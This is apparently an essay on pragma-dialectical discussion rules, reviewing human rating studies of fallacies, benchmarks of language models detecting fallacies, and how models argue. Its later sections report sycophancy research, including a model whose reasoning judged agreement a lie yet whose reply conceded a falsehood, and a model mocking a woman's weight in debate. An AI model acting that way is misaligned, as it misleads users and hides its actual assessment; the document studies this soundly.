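Even if the pupils weren't rating manners, they may have been applying some standard other than the Freedom Rule. *The Conventional Validity of Pragma-Dialectical Theory* (De Angelis, 2012) discusses a dialogue in which a child asks for more pocket money and the parent threatens to box the child's ears. Someone could call the threat unreasonable because it stops the child from arguing, or because hitting children is wrong. Only the first reason supports the Freedom Rule. Direct threats have the lowest mean in the table, 1.86, but this is some of the weakest evidence that people accept the rule, since nearly everyone objects to threats for other reasons.

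In another dialogue, a student whose research isn't good enough to graduate protests that the whole family is already invited to the ceremony. De Angelis notes that a respondent might object to the pressure on the examiner, or might think the invitations are irrelevant to the quality of the research. Van Eemeren could accept both objections, but the second falls under the Relevance Rule, and a single reasonableness rating doesn't show which objection the respondent had.

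De Angelis also doubts that the scale suits the theory. In pragma-dialectics a move either breaks a rule or doesn't, but the pupils rated moves on a seven-point scale. De Angelis concedes that some breaches may harm a discussion more than others, which would justify a scale. But then the ratings measure how bad a move seems, and people could agree on how bad moves are while disagreeing about which ones break the rule.

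Two dialogues about taboo subjects fit the theory less well. In one, a speaker says research has proved that white people are more intelligent than black people, and the other speaker calls this racist twaddle and the subject unmentionable. In the other, a politician calls the policy on euthanasia antiquated, and an opponent refuses to discuss it because euthanasia is taboo. Both refusals break the Freedom Rule, but respondents found only the second unreasonable. Van Eemeren and colleagues thought that respondents had missed the fallacy in the first because they agreed with the person who committed it. De Angelis suggests that they may have accepted the first refusal because they thought a claim so plainly wrong doesn't deserve discussion.

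The ratings fit both van Eemeren and colleagues' account, in which people accept the Freedom Rule but apply it badly, and De Angelis's, in which people accept a narrower rule that doesn't protect every standpoint. Deciding between them would require a follow-up question about whether anyone should be allowed to defend the claim.

De Angelis concludes that nobody has yet convincingly shown the rules to be conventionally valid, partly because respondents in most cases seemed unable to say why a move was fallacious. But in the Dutch follow-up on personal attacks, the researchers could classify 59% of the answers, so "most" is too strong for that study. De Angelis sensibly suggests a tougher test, looking for breaches that people might have reason to approve of. Suppose a candidate in a local election, with little airtime, declines to answer an opponent's attack on her party's record in national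 government and keeps talking about the town. She has arguably broken the Obligation to Defend Rule. If voters approve, they put another purpose above critical discussion, at least on television.

### Six untested rules and some well-disguised threats

The researchers tested breaches of only four of the ten rules. They left out the Standpoint, Relevance, Unexpressed Premise, Starting Point, Validity and Language Use Rules, so they have no ratings for straw men or begging the question. In the Dutch follow-up, 64 of the written answers complained that a reply wasn't relevant, which suggests that people care about relevance. It doesn't show that they would recognise an irrelevant *defence* of a standpoint, which is what the Relevance Rule forbids.

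The researchers also wrote the dialogues to be clear cases. This suited their purpose, since they wanted to know which norms people hold, and subtle examples would also have tested how observant people are. But real arguers have reason to hide their fallacies, so the group later studied disguised ones.

One way to disguise a threat is to word it as advice. Both link what the listener does to an unpleasant consequence, but someone who makes a threat would bring about the consequence, while an adviser only points it out. *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated* (2014) gives the example of Sally, who is tired of her neighbour John's barking dog. In the open version, she threatens to harm the dog if John keeps denying the problem. In the disguised version, she strongly advises him to stop the barking and adds that he wouldn't like it if somebody harmed his beloved dog.

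In the first of two experiments, 93 Dutch secondary school pupils rated open threats 2.81 on average and disguised threats 4.39. Sound arguments scored above 5. In the second, with 128 older students and new dialogues, the averages for open and disguised threats were 2.74 and 3.76. The open threats were fairly mild, such as an employee's hint about an employer's dubious tax returns, so disguising them could raise the ratings less than disguising threats of violence could have.

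The researchers take the middling scores to mean that people were in doubt, but the scores could also mean that people saw through some disguises and not others. Some of the examples can also be read more charitably. In one, a stage manager advises an actress to wear a costume she hates, because it would be a nuisance to have to look for another leading actress. A pupil who found that reasonable may have taken it as a clumsy plea rather than missed a threat. A disguised fallacy has to allow an innocent reading, so the researchers' judgment that these examples are fallacies is less secure than it was for the open threats.

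The same thing happened with other fallacies. According to van Eemeren and Garssen, people judged abusive attacks less harshly when they looked like criticism of someone posing as an authority. Their paper *And then you are left holding the baby* (2019) examines appeals to consequences. One way to disguise these is with phrases such as "should be regarded as", which can either describe something or recommend a way of treating it. "People should be regarded as having free will, because otherwise punishment would seem unfair" can be read as a poor argument that free will exists or a passable one for acting as if it did. People again judged the disguised version less harshly. *For your own good* (2026) reports that an experiment in China confirmed the Dutch result for threats worded as advice.

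### Why agreement should matter

Van Eemeren and colleagues acknowledge that data on whether people rate breaches as unreasonable can neither prove nor refute the problem-validity of the rules, because that would mean inferring what people ought to do from what they approve of. It is therefore unclear what even unanimous ratings would do for the theory. In *Why Study The Overlap Between "Ought" And "Is" Anyways?*, the philosopher Frank Zenker (2010) asks why, in that case, anyone should compare the rules with the judgement of people who have never learned them. If untrained people disagree with the experts, he writes, perhaps "so be it". He argues that if a rule helps to resolve differences, people who come to understand it will see why and accept it for that reason.

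Lotte van Poppel, another argumentation scholar, replied to Zenker that pragma-dialecticians want to improve how people argue, and are less likely to succeed if people reject their norms. Zenker considered this practical point irrelevant to the theoretical question, and thought the data were mainly useful for showing what people can and can't do without training. Van Eemeren and Garssen later made an argument similar to van Poppel's, that rules can't help the parties resolve a real difference of opinion if the parties don't accept them.

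The practical answer seems good enough for limited purposes. If Owen tells Ruth that she has shifted the burden of proof, this will persuade her only if she agrees that people shouldn't do that. So a rule is usable between two people partly because they accept it, though their acceptance doesn't make it correct. The average rating from a class of Dutch teenagers is only indirect evidence of whether Ruth and Owen accept a rule.

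Two smaller experiments give slightly more direct evidence of whether people accept the rules. *The Extended Pragma-Dialectical Argumentation Theory Empirically Interpreted* also reports the first, in which 56 pupils rated personal attacks and predicted how friends or relatives would rate similar ones. The two sets of ratings did not differ significantly. In the second, 59 pupils rated how far each reply violated a norm, and they put the three kinds of attack in the usual order. So people seem to treat these standards as ones that those around them share and can be held to. The researchers left open whether people follow the standards in their own arguments.

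### Using human ratings for an AI checker

A developer could collect ratings like these and train a language model to predict them. The model would learn what people find reasonable, which is close to the rules in clear cases but less so in others. It would accept many "you too" replies in casual conversation, have trouble distinguishing a *reductio* from a fallacy that imitates one, and accept declaring a subject taboo if most raters disliked the standpoint. Disguised fallacies would be the biggest problem because AI systems usually write politely, so any improper pressure they put on an opponent will probably look more like Sally's advice than her threat.

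For training, then, it would be better to use verdicts from people who know the rules. The Amsterdam researchers did something similar. According to De Angelis, they had theorists trained in pragma-dialectics sort the examples into fallacious and non-fallacious, in addition to having pupils rate them. Ordinary people's ratings would instead show whether users are likely to accept the checker's verdicts. Users may still need an explanation when a checker correctly flags a "you too" argument in a conversation at breakfast.

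Average ratings also can't show that a norm is checkable, because that depends on whether independent checkers reach the same verdict. Zenker points out that averages don't show how far individuals differed. A mean of 4 could come from raters who all chose 4, or from raters who split evenly between 1 and 7. The first study reports a reliability of .75 for the whole test, and between .51 and .69 for the separate kinds of attack, but this measures how consistently pupils judged similar dialogues, not how many of them would agree that a particular reply broke a rule. A developer should record each rater's verdict separately and calculate the rate of agreement for each rule.

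Raters would also need a narrower question than "How reasonable is this?" For the Freedom Rule, the question might be whether the reply answers what the other party said or only denies their right to say it. Raters should also give a reason, so that the developer can discard judgments based on politeness or on dislike of the standpoint. They would probably need some training first, since 41% of the written answers in the Dutch follow-up were blank or unclassifiable, even though the dialogues were short and simple.

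The experiments offer a useful way to test a finished checker. The developer could give it pairs of equally rude replies, only one of which breaks a rule, and see whether it flags both. The developer could also keep a reply such as "I refuse to discuss that" the same and change the standpoint it answers from a popular one to a repugnant one. The checker's verdict should stay the same under the Freedom Rule, although many human raters would change theirs.

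## Tests of whether language models can spot violations

A language model is an obvious candidate for a referee because it can process ordinary prose, unlike the Critical Discussion Game. Researchers have tested models on fallacies for several years, but mostly on an easier task than refereeing.

In the usual test, a model reads a short text and picks a label from a fixed list. One widely used collection, LOGIC, has 2,449 examples in 13 categories, mostly from quiz websites for students. A typical example, "She is the best because she is better than anyone else", contains everything the model needs to identify it as circular reasoning.

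A referee often needs a record of each side's commitments to spot a violation. In the dispute about the machine on Mars, system A's remark that "what matters is preserved" broke a rule only because A had been defending a different claim, so a model couldn't catch the violation without that record. A referee also has to leave most remarks alone, but many of the tests contain only fallacies.

### Asking which rule a remark breaks

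In *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o directly on the ten rules. They took 43 clear examples from a 1987 article by van Eemeren and Grootendorst and wrote a close variation on each. For example, "He just says so because he wants to be elected" became a remark about a woman who only agrees because she wants to win approval. The models had to say which rule each remark broke, and an answer counted as right only if the explanation was right too.

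Without further help, GPT-4 scored 49%, GPT-3.5 30% and GPT-4o 13%. Adding definitions of the ten rules to the prompt raised GPT-4o to 39% but lowered GPT-4 to 42% and GPT-3.5 to 12%. When the prompt also contained a worked example with its reasoning, GPT-4o reached 86%.

The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because in the prompt that Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz print, the worked example breaks the same rule as the remark the model has to classify. The example labels a veiled threat about someone's career as a violation of the Freedom Rule, and the model then has to classify a veiled threat about a personal relationship. It could score well by repeating the example's label, but a referee would get no such hint. The samples are also tiny, with at most four remarks each for the Relevance and Unexpressed Premise Rules.

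Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz matched six categories from LOGIC to four of the rules, and the models did much worse on those examples. GPT-4 scored 29% and the other two 23%, even with two worked examples in the prompt. No model got more than 10% of the personal attacks right. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz suggest that LOGIC's attacks are subtler than the ones from 1987.

Some of the labels are doubtful, though. The study counts "You're too ugly to be class president!" as a breach of the Freedom Rule, but without the surrounding discussion nobody can tell whether it stopped anyone from putting forward a standpoint. The study gives the same label to "If you love your family, you'll buy this new stealth security system". Van Eemeren and Garssen put playing on an audience's feelings under the Relevance Rule, so "Relevance" would be a defensible answer, but it would be marked wrong.

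Every remark in the study breaks a rule, so the scores don't measure how often the models would wrongly flag a remark that breaks none. All three models are also old now, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

### Naming the fallacy

Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, tested six somewhat newer models on LOGIC's own categories. They first had Llama 3.3 explain what was wrong with each training example. Then o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, used the examples and explanations to write a few patterns for each category. One pattern is "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven." The six models then classified new examples with these patterns in the prompt.

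The patterns helped every model. They raised o4-mini's accuracy from 61.7% to 72.2%, and adding similar solved examples brought it to 74.2%, the best result in the study. The models still did worst on fallacies that depend on meaning or context, scoring about 22% lower on average than on fallacies with a clearer structure. GPT-4.1-mini missed every case of equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning during the argument.

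In one example, a teaching assistant suggests giving a few extra points to students who completed a hard assignment, and the professor replies that students won't bother working if everyone gets a perfect score for no reason. The reply is a straw man, which a reader can see only by comparing it with the suggestion. Papadopulos and colleagues had four models write out the argument's structure before classifying it, and only o4-mini classified it correctly. GPT-4.1-mini called it a hasty generalisation, Llama a false cause and Gemma a deductive fallacy.

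Together, the two studies cover all ten rules, though some only barely. The percentages below are GPT-4o's scores on the 1987 examples when the prompt included the definitions but no worked example.

| Rule | GPT-4o's score | Nearest material in LOGIC, and how models did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | 85% | Personal attacks, among the easier categories to name |
| 2. Obligation to Defend | 75% | Evading the burden of proof, which models recognised within a mixed category |
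| 3. Standpoint | 33% | Straw men, with moderate accuracy |
| 4. Relevance | 0% | Red herrings, with moderate accuracy |
| 5. Unexpressed Premise | 0% | None |
| 6. Starting Point | 0% | Circular reasoning, the easiest category for every model |
| 7. Validity | 0% | Deductive fallacies, among the easier categories |
| 8. Argument Scheme | 14% | Hasty generalisation, false cause and irrelevant authority, among the easier categories |
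| 9. Concluding | 33% | Arguments from ignorance, with no separate score |
| 10. Language Use | 66% | Equivocation, among the hardest categories |

Models that readily identify circular reasoning may fail to link it to the Starting Point Rule. A developer could avoid this problem by asking the model about the fallacy and letting a program look up the rule. Merging some rules may also be sensible. Even with worked examples, the GPT models usually labelled breaches of the Unexpressed Premise Rule as breaches of the Standpoint Rule. Both breaches misrepresent what someone is committed to, and an organiser who wants to stop that may not care which name the checker uses.

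A logic program is still a safer choice than a language model for checking the Validity Rule when the reasoning is explicit. Philosophy has many arguments that are valid but sound unacceptable, or invalid but sound fine, and *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that reasoning models' scores fell substantially on such arguments.

### Working out what a remark argues for

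A model can't judge whether a remark breaks a rule until it has understood which side the remark is on. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, tested ten models on this simpler task, including GPT-5.2, the newest of the ten. The models read sentences on topics such as school uniforms and the death penalty, and said whether each one argued for the proposal, against it or neither. GPT-5.2 was right 78.0% of the time. On a second collection, taken from debate websites, it had only "for" and "against" to choose from and was right 91.9% of the time. Asking in four different wordings and taking a vote raised both scores slightly.

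The models' most common mistake was to find an argument in a neutral sentence. Among sentences that did contain an argument, they had the most trouble with those using "but" or "although", because they sometimes mistook the point a speaker was conceding for the one the speaker was making. A referee that made this mistake would record commitments the speaker never took on, and might then accuse the speaker of contradicting them.

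Pietroń and colleagues also counted about 800 cases in which models missed implicit criticism and about 1,400 involving counterfactual or ironic reasoning. One model found no argument in a rhetorical question that asked why schools should force students to wear uniforms they don't like. Another misread "Should we ban birth control altogether then since we'd be killing a 'human'?" as an argument against abortion. The question is a *reductio* that attacks the case against abortion by drawing an absurd consequence from it. GPT-5.2 identified speakers' intentions better than the other leading models, but it still had difficulty with concessions and with arguments that make several points at once, both of which are normal in philosophical prose.

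### Following a conversation

Tests on conversations are closer to refereeing a discussion, but the closest ones don't cover the ten rules. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), models labelled replies in five-turn political conversations by whether they challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified what the other party had said. On 100 replies that people had also labelled, the models scored 87.4 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and gives each label equal weight.

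This is the most encouraging result for a referee, because a referee keeping a record of the discussion has to tell acceptance from challenge. But the referee also has to record the content accurately, including qualifications such as "gradual" in the Mars dispute.

*Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026) uses 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked the other's character and the other replied. A person and two models sorted the replies by whether they denied the charge, undercut the reasoning behind it or attacked back. The person's agreement with the models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62 for GPT 5.1 and 0.63 for Grok 4.1. Kappa is 0 if two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. A checker for the Freedom Rule would also have to judge the attack itself.

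Other work on the same kind of debate still examines one sentence at a time. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a fallacy-detection competition with 18,925 items, in which systems could use the text, the audio or both. Audio might help systems detect sarcasm, but it wouldn't help them recognize that someone dropped a claim ten minutes earlier.

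Single-sentence scores may also overstate how well a model would do in a conversation. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) gave models the same problems as stand-alone questions and as part of a dialogue. On one task, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.91 on the stand-alone questions and 0.25 in the dialogue. The drop may be smaller for larger models, and a program that keeps the log would do some of the work for them.

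### How far people agree

A developer would normally validate a checker against human labels, and the test can't be more reliable than those labels. If two careful annotators disagree about one remark in ten, a checker that agrees with one of them 98% of the time has probably learned that person's habits along with the norm.

Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, had two people judge whether 60 arguments, mostly from Reddit, were fallacious. The two agreed on 88.3% (kappa 0.77). Two raters agreed on 84.0% of 100 arguments written by GPT-4 (kappa 0.68). Agreement on the sentences about school uniforms and similar topics in the study by Pietroń and colleagues had a kappa of 0.723.

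These figures are respectable, but more annotator training might not remove the remaining disagreements, because some examples are open to philosophical dispute. Singh's annotators disagreed about "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist." One saw a false choice that left out agnosticism, and the other saw a definition. They also disagreed about "Think of the poor families being torn apart!", which may be an appeal to pity or a morally relevant fact.

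When a model disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. Pietroń and colleagues had an annotator recheck 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the original labels. The annotator sided with GPT-5.2 on 87 of them, about a fifth, and considered 205 borderline. This was one person's opinion and covered only the disagreements, so GPT-5.2 and the original annotators may both have been wrong about other sentences.

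None of these figures measures how well annotators agree about a pragma-dialectical rule. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz took their labels from the 1987 article or assigned them to whole categories, and they report no agreement rate between independent annotators. The earlier grades for how checkable each rule is therefore remain untested predictions about what annotators would do.

### False alarms on good arguments

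A climate argument that cites a climatologist can look almost exactly like one that cites a talk-show host, but only the second is a fallacy. A checker that flags both would be useless for the Argument Scheme Rule. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, found that the standard tests rarely check whether a model can tell such arguments apart. Two annotators read 183 texts that four benchmarks count as free of fallacies, and only three were sound arguments that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies. The rest included bare opinions, off-topic remarks and arguments of other kinds, so a detector could pass by treating every appeal to authority as a fallacy.

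Singh and colleagues therefore had a model write a sound argument to match each fallacy, on the same topic and using the same scheme properly. Human annotators checked a sample of 72 and judged 67 valid. The detectors still flagged many of the sound arguments as fallacies.

| Detector | Benchmark's own non-fallacies flagged | Matching sound arguments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the benchmark | 16.6% | 58.9% |
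| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |

In another collection, the classifier did especially badly on justified appeals to authority. It flagged 78.8% of them as fallacies, compared with 11.7% of the collection's own non-fallacies.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the detectors were simply flagging machine-written prose by producing a second batch of arguments in the same way, but with a different scheme from the original fallacy. The classifier labelled these arguments with the fallacy corresponding to their new scheme 85.9% of the time, and with the original fallacy only 0.4% of the time. It had learned to recognise the scheme, but not to tell whether the argument used it correctly. The language models showed the same tendency, though the more capable of the two Claude models showed it less.

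The wording of the question makes a large difference. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which type of fallacy it contained, both Claude models flagged the matching sound arguments less often than the benchmark's own non-fallacies. In Singh's earlier study, Llama 3.3 70B wrongly flagged 18.7% of 150 sound arguments with a carefully written prompt and 74.0% with one that simply asked whether the argument had a logical fallacy. It caught nearly every real fallacy with both prompts.

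Letting a model reason at length may not solve the problem. Singh and colleagues ran their language models without step-by-step reasoning, and adding it might have helped. But *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) found that older reasoning models tended to label sound sentences as fallacious more often than models that answered directly. Asking a narrower question may work better. One of the scheme's critical questions, for example, is whether the person cited is an expert on the subject, and a wrong answer to it is easier to spot than a wrong verdict of "fallacy".

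### What a flag is worth

If violations are rare, false alarms can greatly outnumber them even when the false-alarm rate is modest. The best figures for estimating this effect come from Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026*, a competition whose organisers chose each sound argument because it resembled a fallacy. The winning system caught 78.3% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 16.9% of the sound arguments (Touché, 2026).

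Some competitors scored about 96% on text that the organisers had rewritten with knowledge of the right answers. In one example, the organisers added "That's all the proof anyone needs" to a complaint about two unreliable Hondas. A simple program that counted words scored about 88% on the rewritten text, so the competitors' scores are little evidence of how well a model would do a referee's task.

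Suppose that 5% of the moves in a discussion break a rule. This rate is an assumption, while the other two are Touché's measurements. Out of 1,000 moves, 50 would be violations, and the checker would flag about 39 of them. It would also flag about 161 of the 950 sound moves. The share of flags that are real violations is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.783}{0.05 \times 0.783 + 0.95 \times 0.169} \approx 0.20.$$

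If only 5% of moves were violations, four out of five of the checker's accusations would be false. In the competition, where about half the arguments were fallacious, about 82% of its flags were right. To match that accuracy at the 5% rate, the checker would have to cut its false alarm rate from 16.9% to about 1%.

The real figure could be better, because Touché uses sound arguments selected for being easy to mistake for fallacies, and most moves in a discussion are less confusing. It could also be worse, because a referee must apply ten rules. If each rule had its own checker, and each checker independently flagged 2% of sound moves (again an assumption), about 18% of sound moves would get at least one flag.

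With error rates like these, an organiser shouldn't automatically penalise a system for every move the checker flags. The checker could instead quote the flagged words and any earlier commitment they conflict with, and the accused system could then respond. If A has changed its standpoint, the two quotations will show it. If the checker flags an appeal to an expert, A can explain why that person is qualified, which a good antagonist would have asked it to do anyway.

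## How language models argue, measured against the rules

The estimate that four out of five flags would be false assumed that 5% of moves break a rule. The true rate depends on how the models argue. Most researchers who have studied this weren't testing pragma-dialectics, but they have recorded a good deal of conduct that the ten rules cover, such as how models reply to insults and how easily they drop a claim.

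### Replying to a character attack

*Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* compared candidates' replies to 97 character attacks from US presidential debates with the replies of five models put in the same position. For example, a candidate accused of lacking the stamina to be president can deny it by citing all the travelling she has done, argue that the charge has no bearing on her fitness for office, or call her opponent a corrupt liar.

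The candidates attacked back 32% of the time. Models playing a generic debater did so 15% of the time, and models playing the actual candidate 17%. The paper treats this gap as a deficiency. It holds that an argument in political debate counts only if the speaker is credible, so a candidate who destroys the opponent's credibility also defeats the opponent's charge. The paper blames safety training for making models neglect this legitimate move. It doesn't test that explanation, which would require comparing the same model before and after safety training. The rates for generic debaters ranged from 3% for GPT 4.1 mini to 24% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, so any effect of safety training must differ a lot between models.

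Under the Freedom Rule, the same figures can count in the models' favour. Calling the opponent a liar does not show that the candidate has stamina. It only suggests that nobody should listen to the person who raised the doubt. Such an attack is often a "you too" reply, which is a fallacy under the theory, though Dutch pupils rated it slightly reasonable. One candidate, accused of embarrassing women on television, replied that his opponent had attacked women as well, which would not answer the charge even if it were true. The other two kinds of reply correspond to the two kinds of doubt that the fifteen-rule procedure allows, about whether a reason is true and whether it supports the standpoint. The generic debaters kept to these two kinds of reply 85% of the time and the candidates 68%.

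Some counterattacks are legitimate, so those percentages aren't compliance rates. The paper mentions two critical questions for any personal attack: is the accusation true, and is it relevant to the claim? A speaker's honesty is relevant when the claim rests on the speaker's word, as with a sole witness, or when the speaker has brought it up, as the boastful scientist did in the Amsterdam dialogues. It is also relevant when the standpoint is about a person, as is common in elections. If two candidates each claim that they would make the better president, one candidate's corruption is a good argument against that candidate's claim, though it doesn't answer doubts about the other's stamina. The researchers did not sort the counterattacks into sound and unsound ones, so it is unknown how many of the 32% broke the rule.

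Counterattacks are less excusable in philosophy, where the standpoint is seldom about the speaker. In the dispute about the machine on Mars, B's objection about two copies would be just as strong even if B had a record of inventing quotations. B's honesty would matter only if B supported a premise by reporting what Williams wrote.

A low rate of counterattacks doesn't show that models can distinguish fair attacks from unfair ones. When the models did counterattack, they often used abusive language. One model, playing a candidate accused of embarrassing women, defended him by mocking a woman's weight.

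### Giving in to bad arguments

A model that commits few fallacies may still be persuaded by them. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models resist fallacious arguments using LoFa, a set of 1,952 factual questions, each with about ten fallacious arguments for a wrong answer. If a model answered a question correctly and didn't change its answer when given the false claim without an argument, the researchers presented up to three fallacious arguments and repeated the question after each one. The model passed if it never switched to the wrong answer, even if it said it was unsure.

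The models tested are all old by now, and their average pass rates ranged from about 60% for Llama-3.1-8B to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. The type of fallacy made a large difference. Llama-3.1-405B resisted 93% of the circular arguments but only 29% of the equivocations. GPT-4 resisted 39% of the appeals to authority on one group of questions, but 71% to 79% on the other three. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 percentage points but lowered it for appeals to authority by about 2.

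It isn't clear that the fallacies persuaded the models. Another model had made up facts to include in the arguments, so a model that accepted the wrong answer may have relied on false evidence rather than missed a flaw in the reasoning. Each argument also repeated the case for the wrong answer, and LoFa had no comparison group of models that were only shown the false claim three more times.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) compared plain repetition with the same words preceded by a fallacy or an emotional appeal. Plain repetition got models to adopt the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations, and the added openings made it slightly less effective. A model that adopts the user's answer after a fallacy might therefore well have done so without it. However, the openings were short, whereas LoFa used whole arguments, so made-up evidence may still have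 an effect of its own.

### Giving in to insistence

Yang and colleagues tested eight recent models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In each conversation the user asked a question and then pressed for a particular answer three times, more directly each time. The kind of question explained far more of the variation in the results than the choice of model, and the user's tactics explained almost none. The table leaves out conversations in which the model agreed with the user from the start.

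| What the user pressed for | How the model could check it | How often it gave in |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | By recalling one fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to an easy logic puzzle | By using one clue | 6.4% |
| An exact figure that nobody knows | It couldn't, but training discourages inventing figures | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | It couldn't, but training discourages taking sides | 13.1% |
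| A wrong answer to a hard logic puzzle | By combining 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Approval of a personal choice | It couldn't, and no trained rule forbids agreeing | 77.0% |

On the hard puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle and 3.5% of the time when they could. Two of the models also ran with maximum reasoning, and at that setting neither gave in on any hard puzzle. So the models' apparent weakness came mostly from being unable to check the answer.

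That is only partly good news for philosophy, because a claim about personal identity is at least as hard to check as a 16-clue puzzle, and extra reasoning can't check it as conclusively. In the closest test, *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used PPT-Bench to put five models under four kinds of philosophical pressure. Each kind made the models inconsistent in different ways, and the best remedy depended on both the model and the kind of pressure.

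Other researchers have challenged models without proposing an answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while false counterclaims changed 15% to 34%. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), when the user said "You are wrong!", Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 93 of its 131 correct answers, GPT-5.2 dropped 30 of 133, and Gemini 3 Pro dropped 14 of 169. Models differ just as much when the user supplies an argument. In *Who Flips?* (2026), the rates at which models changed their answers differed by up to 80 percentage points, whereas the length of the argument changed any one model's rate by at most 10.5 points.

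Three pushes may also be too few to reveal the problem. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. The simulated user had to bring a new argument each time, so the models faced more than repeated insistence. On questions with a false assumption built in, GPT-5.6 Terra eventually asserted the falsehood in 65% of conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 97%, up from 25% and 51% after five turns. These totals include a few cases in which the model didn't know the right answer to begin with.

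In one of these conversations, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. In its written reasoning, the model called agreement a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues could examine this way.

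A referee who follows the principle of externalization would hold DeepSeek V4 Pro to its reply and ignore its reasoning. That seems right for judging the discussion, since the user saw only the reply. But the referee would also record a sincere change of mind where there was none, which is close to Godden's complaint, so a developer who can read the reasoning should do so.

### Is giving in always bad?

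Users are sometimes right to challenge a model's answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The three models that had room for a full reply dropped 4% to 20% of their right answers but corrected 34% to 50% of their wrong ones. When Qwen3-4B was limited to 96 tokens, well under a hundred words, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers instead of 43%.

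Lee gives a formula for the net effect. If $a$ is the share of questions the model first got right, $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrected, and $k$ the share of right answers it dropped, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak.$$

With full replies, Qwen3-4B answered 66% of questions correctly before being challenged ($a = 0.66$). When challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers ($c = 0.432$) and abandoned 13.6% of its correct ones ($k = 0.136$), so the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

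Other results are less encouraging. The two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned 42% and 43% of their correct answers under pushback and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. Tran (2026) found in *Not One Belief* that when users challenged an answer without suggesting another, models abandoned correct answers and almost never fixed wrong ones. When the user suggested an answer, the models tended to adopt it whether or not it was true. Tran's questions called for short answers, which may have left no room for the rethinking that Lee observed.

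In philosophy, nobody can assign a value to $a$, so a developer can't use the formula to tell whether a model that keeps changing its position on free will is improving or drifting.

### Which rule a model breaks by giving in

A user who asks "Are you sure?" breaks no rule, since people may doubt a standpoint without defending anything. The model must then defend its answer. A user who says "No, it's B" has also put forward a standpoint, and breaks the Obligation to Defend Rule if they only repeat it when the model asks for a reason.

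A model that drops its answer may not, strictly speaking, break the same rule, even though the user asked for a defence and got none. The duty to defend a standpoint ends when its owner retracts it, and Krabbe doesn't require someone who gives in to explain why. The case against the model is clearer if it adopts B, because it must then defend this new standpoint when asked, and "you seemed sure" is not an argument for B.

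The ten rules work much better against a party that clings to a failed claim than against one that abandons a good claim too soon. The same gap would let two models finish the Critical Discussion Game in three moves. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst probably had little reason to worry about it, because people in an argument are more often stubborn than too quick to give in, but it is a serious omission for language models.

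A developer could fill the gap by adding a rule that nobody may retract a standpoint under challenge without quoting the objection that defeated it. A checker could apply most of this rule from the transcript, since bare insistence contains no objection to quote. The rule should also accept an error that the model finds while rechecking its own argument, or it would forbid the useful corrections in Lee's experiment. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives some reason to think that showing one's work would help. When a user claimed to be fairly confident, one of Anthropic's Haiku models changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no working. Where models dropped wrong answers more readily than right ones, they had usually worked through the problem again in the reply. A model could invent a weak objection to satisfy the rule, but the other party could then see that objection and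 attack it.

Models can also maintain a disagreement so politely that users may miss it. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), they tend to express disagreement with a false claim in affirmative and indirect phrases, and the phrasing affects how well they correct people's beliefs. If a reply opens with warm agreement and leaves the correction until late in the text, the user may think the dispute is over. That lack of clarity would break the Language Use Rule.

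### Chatbots designed to argue

Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, want chatbots to help people think critically instead of handing them finished answers. They illustrate the problem with a child who tells ChatGPT, "I'd like to convince my parents that I need a new smartphone," and gets back a list of tactics, such as showing responsibility and finding the right moment.

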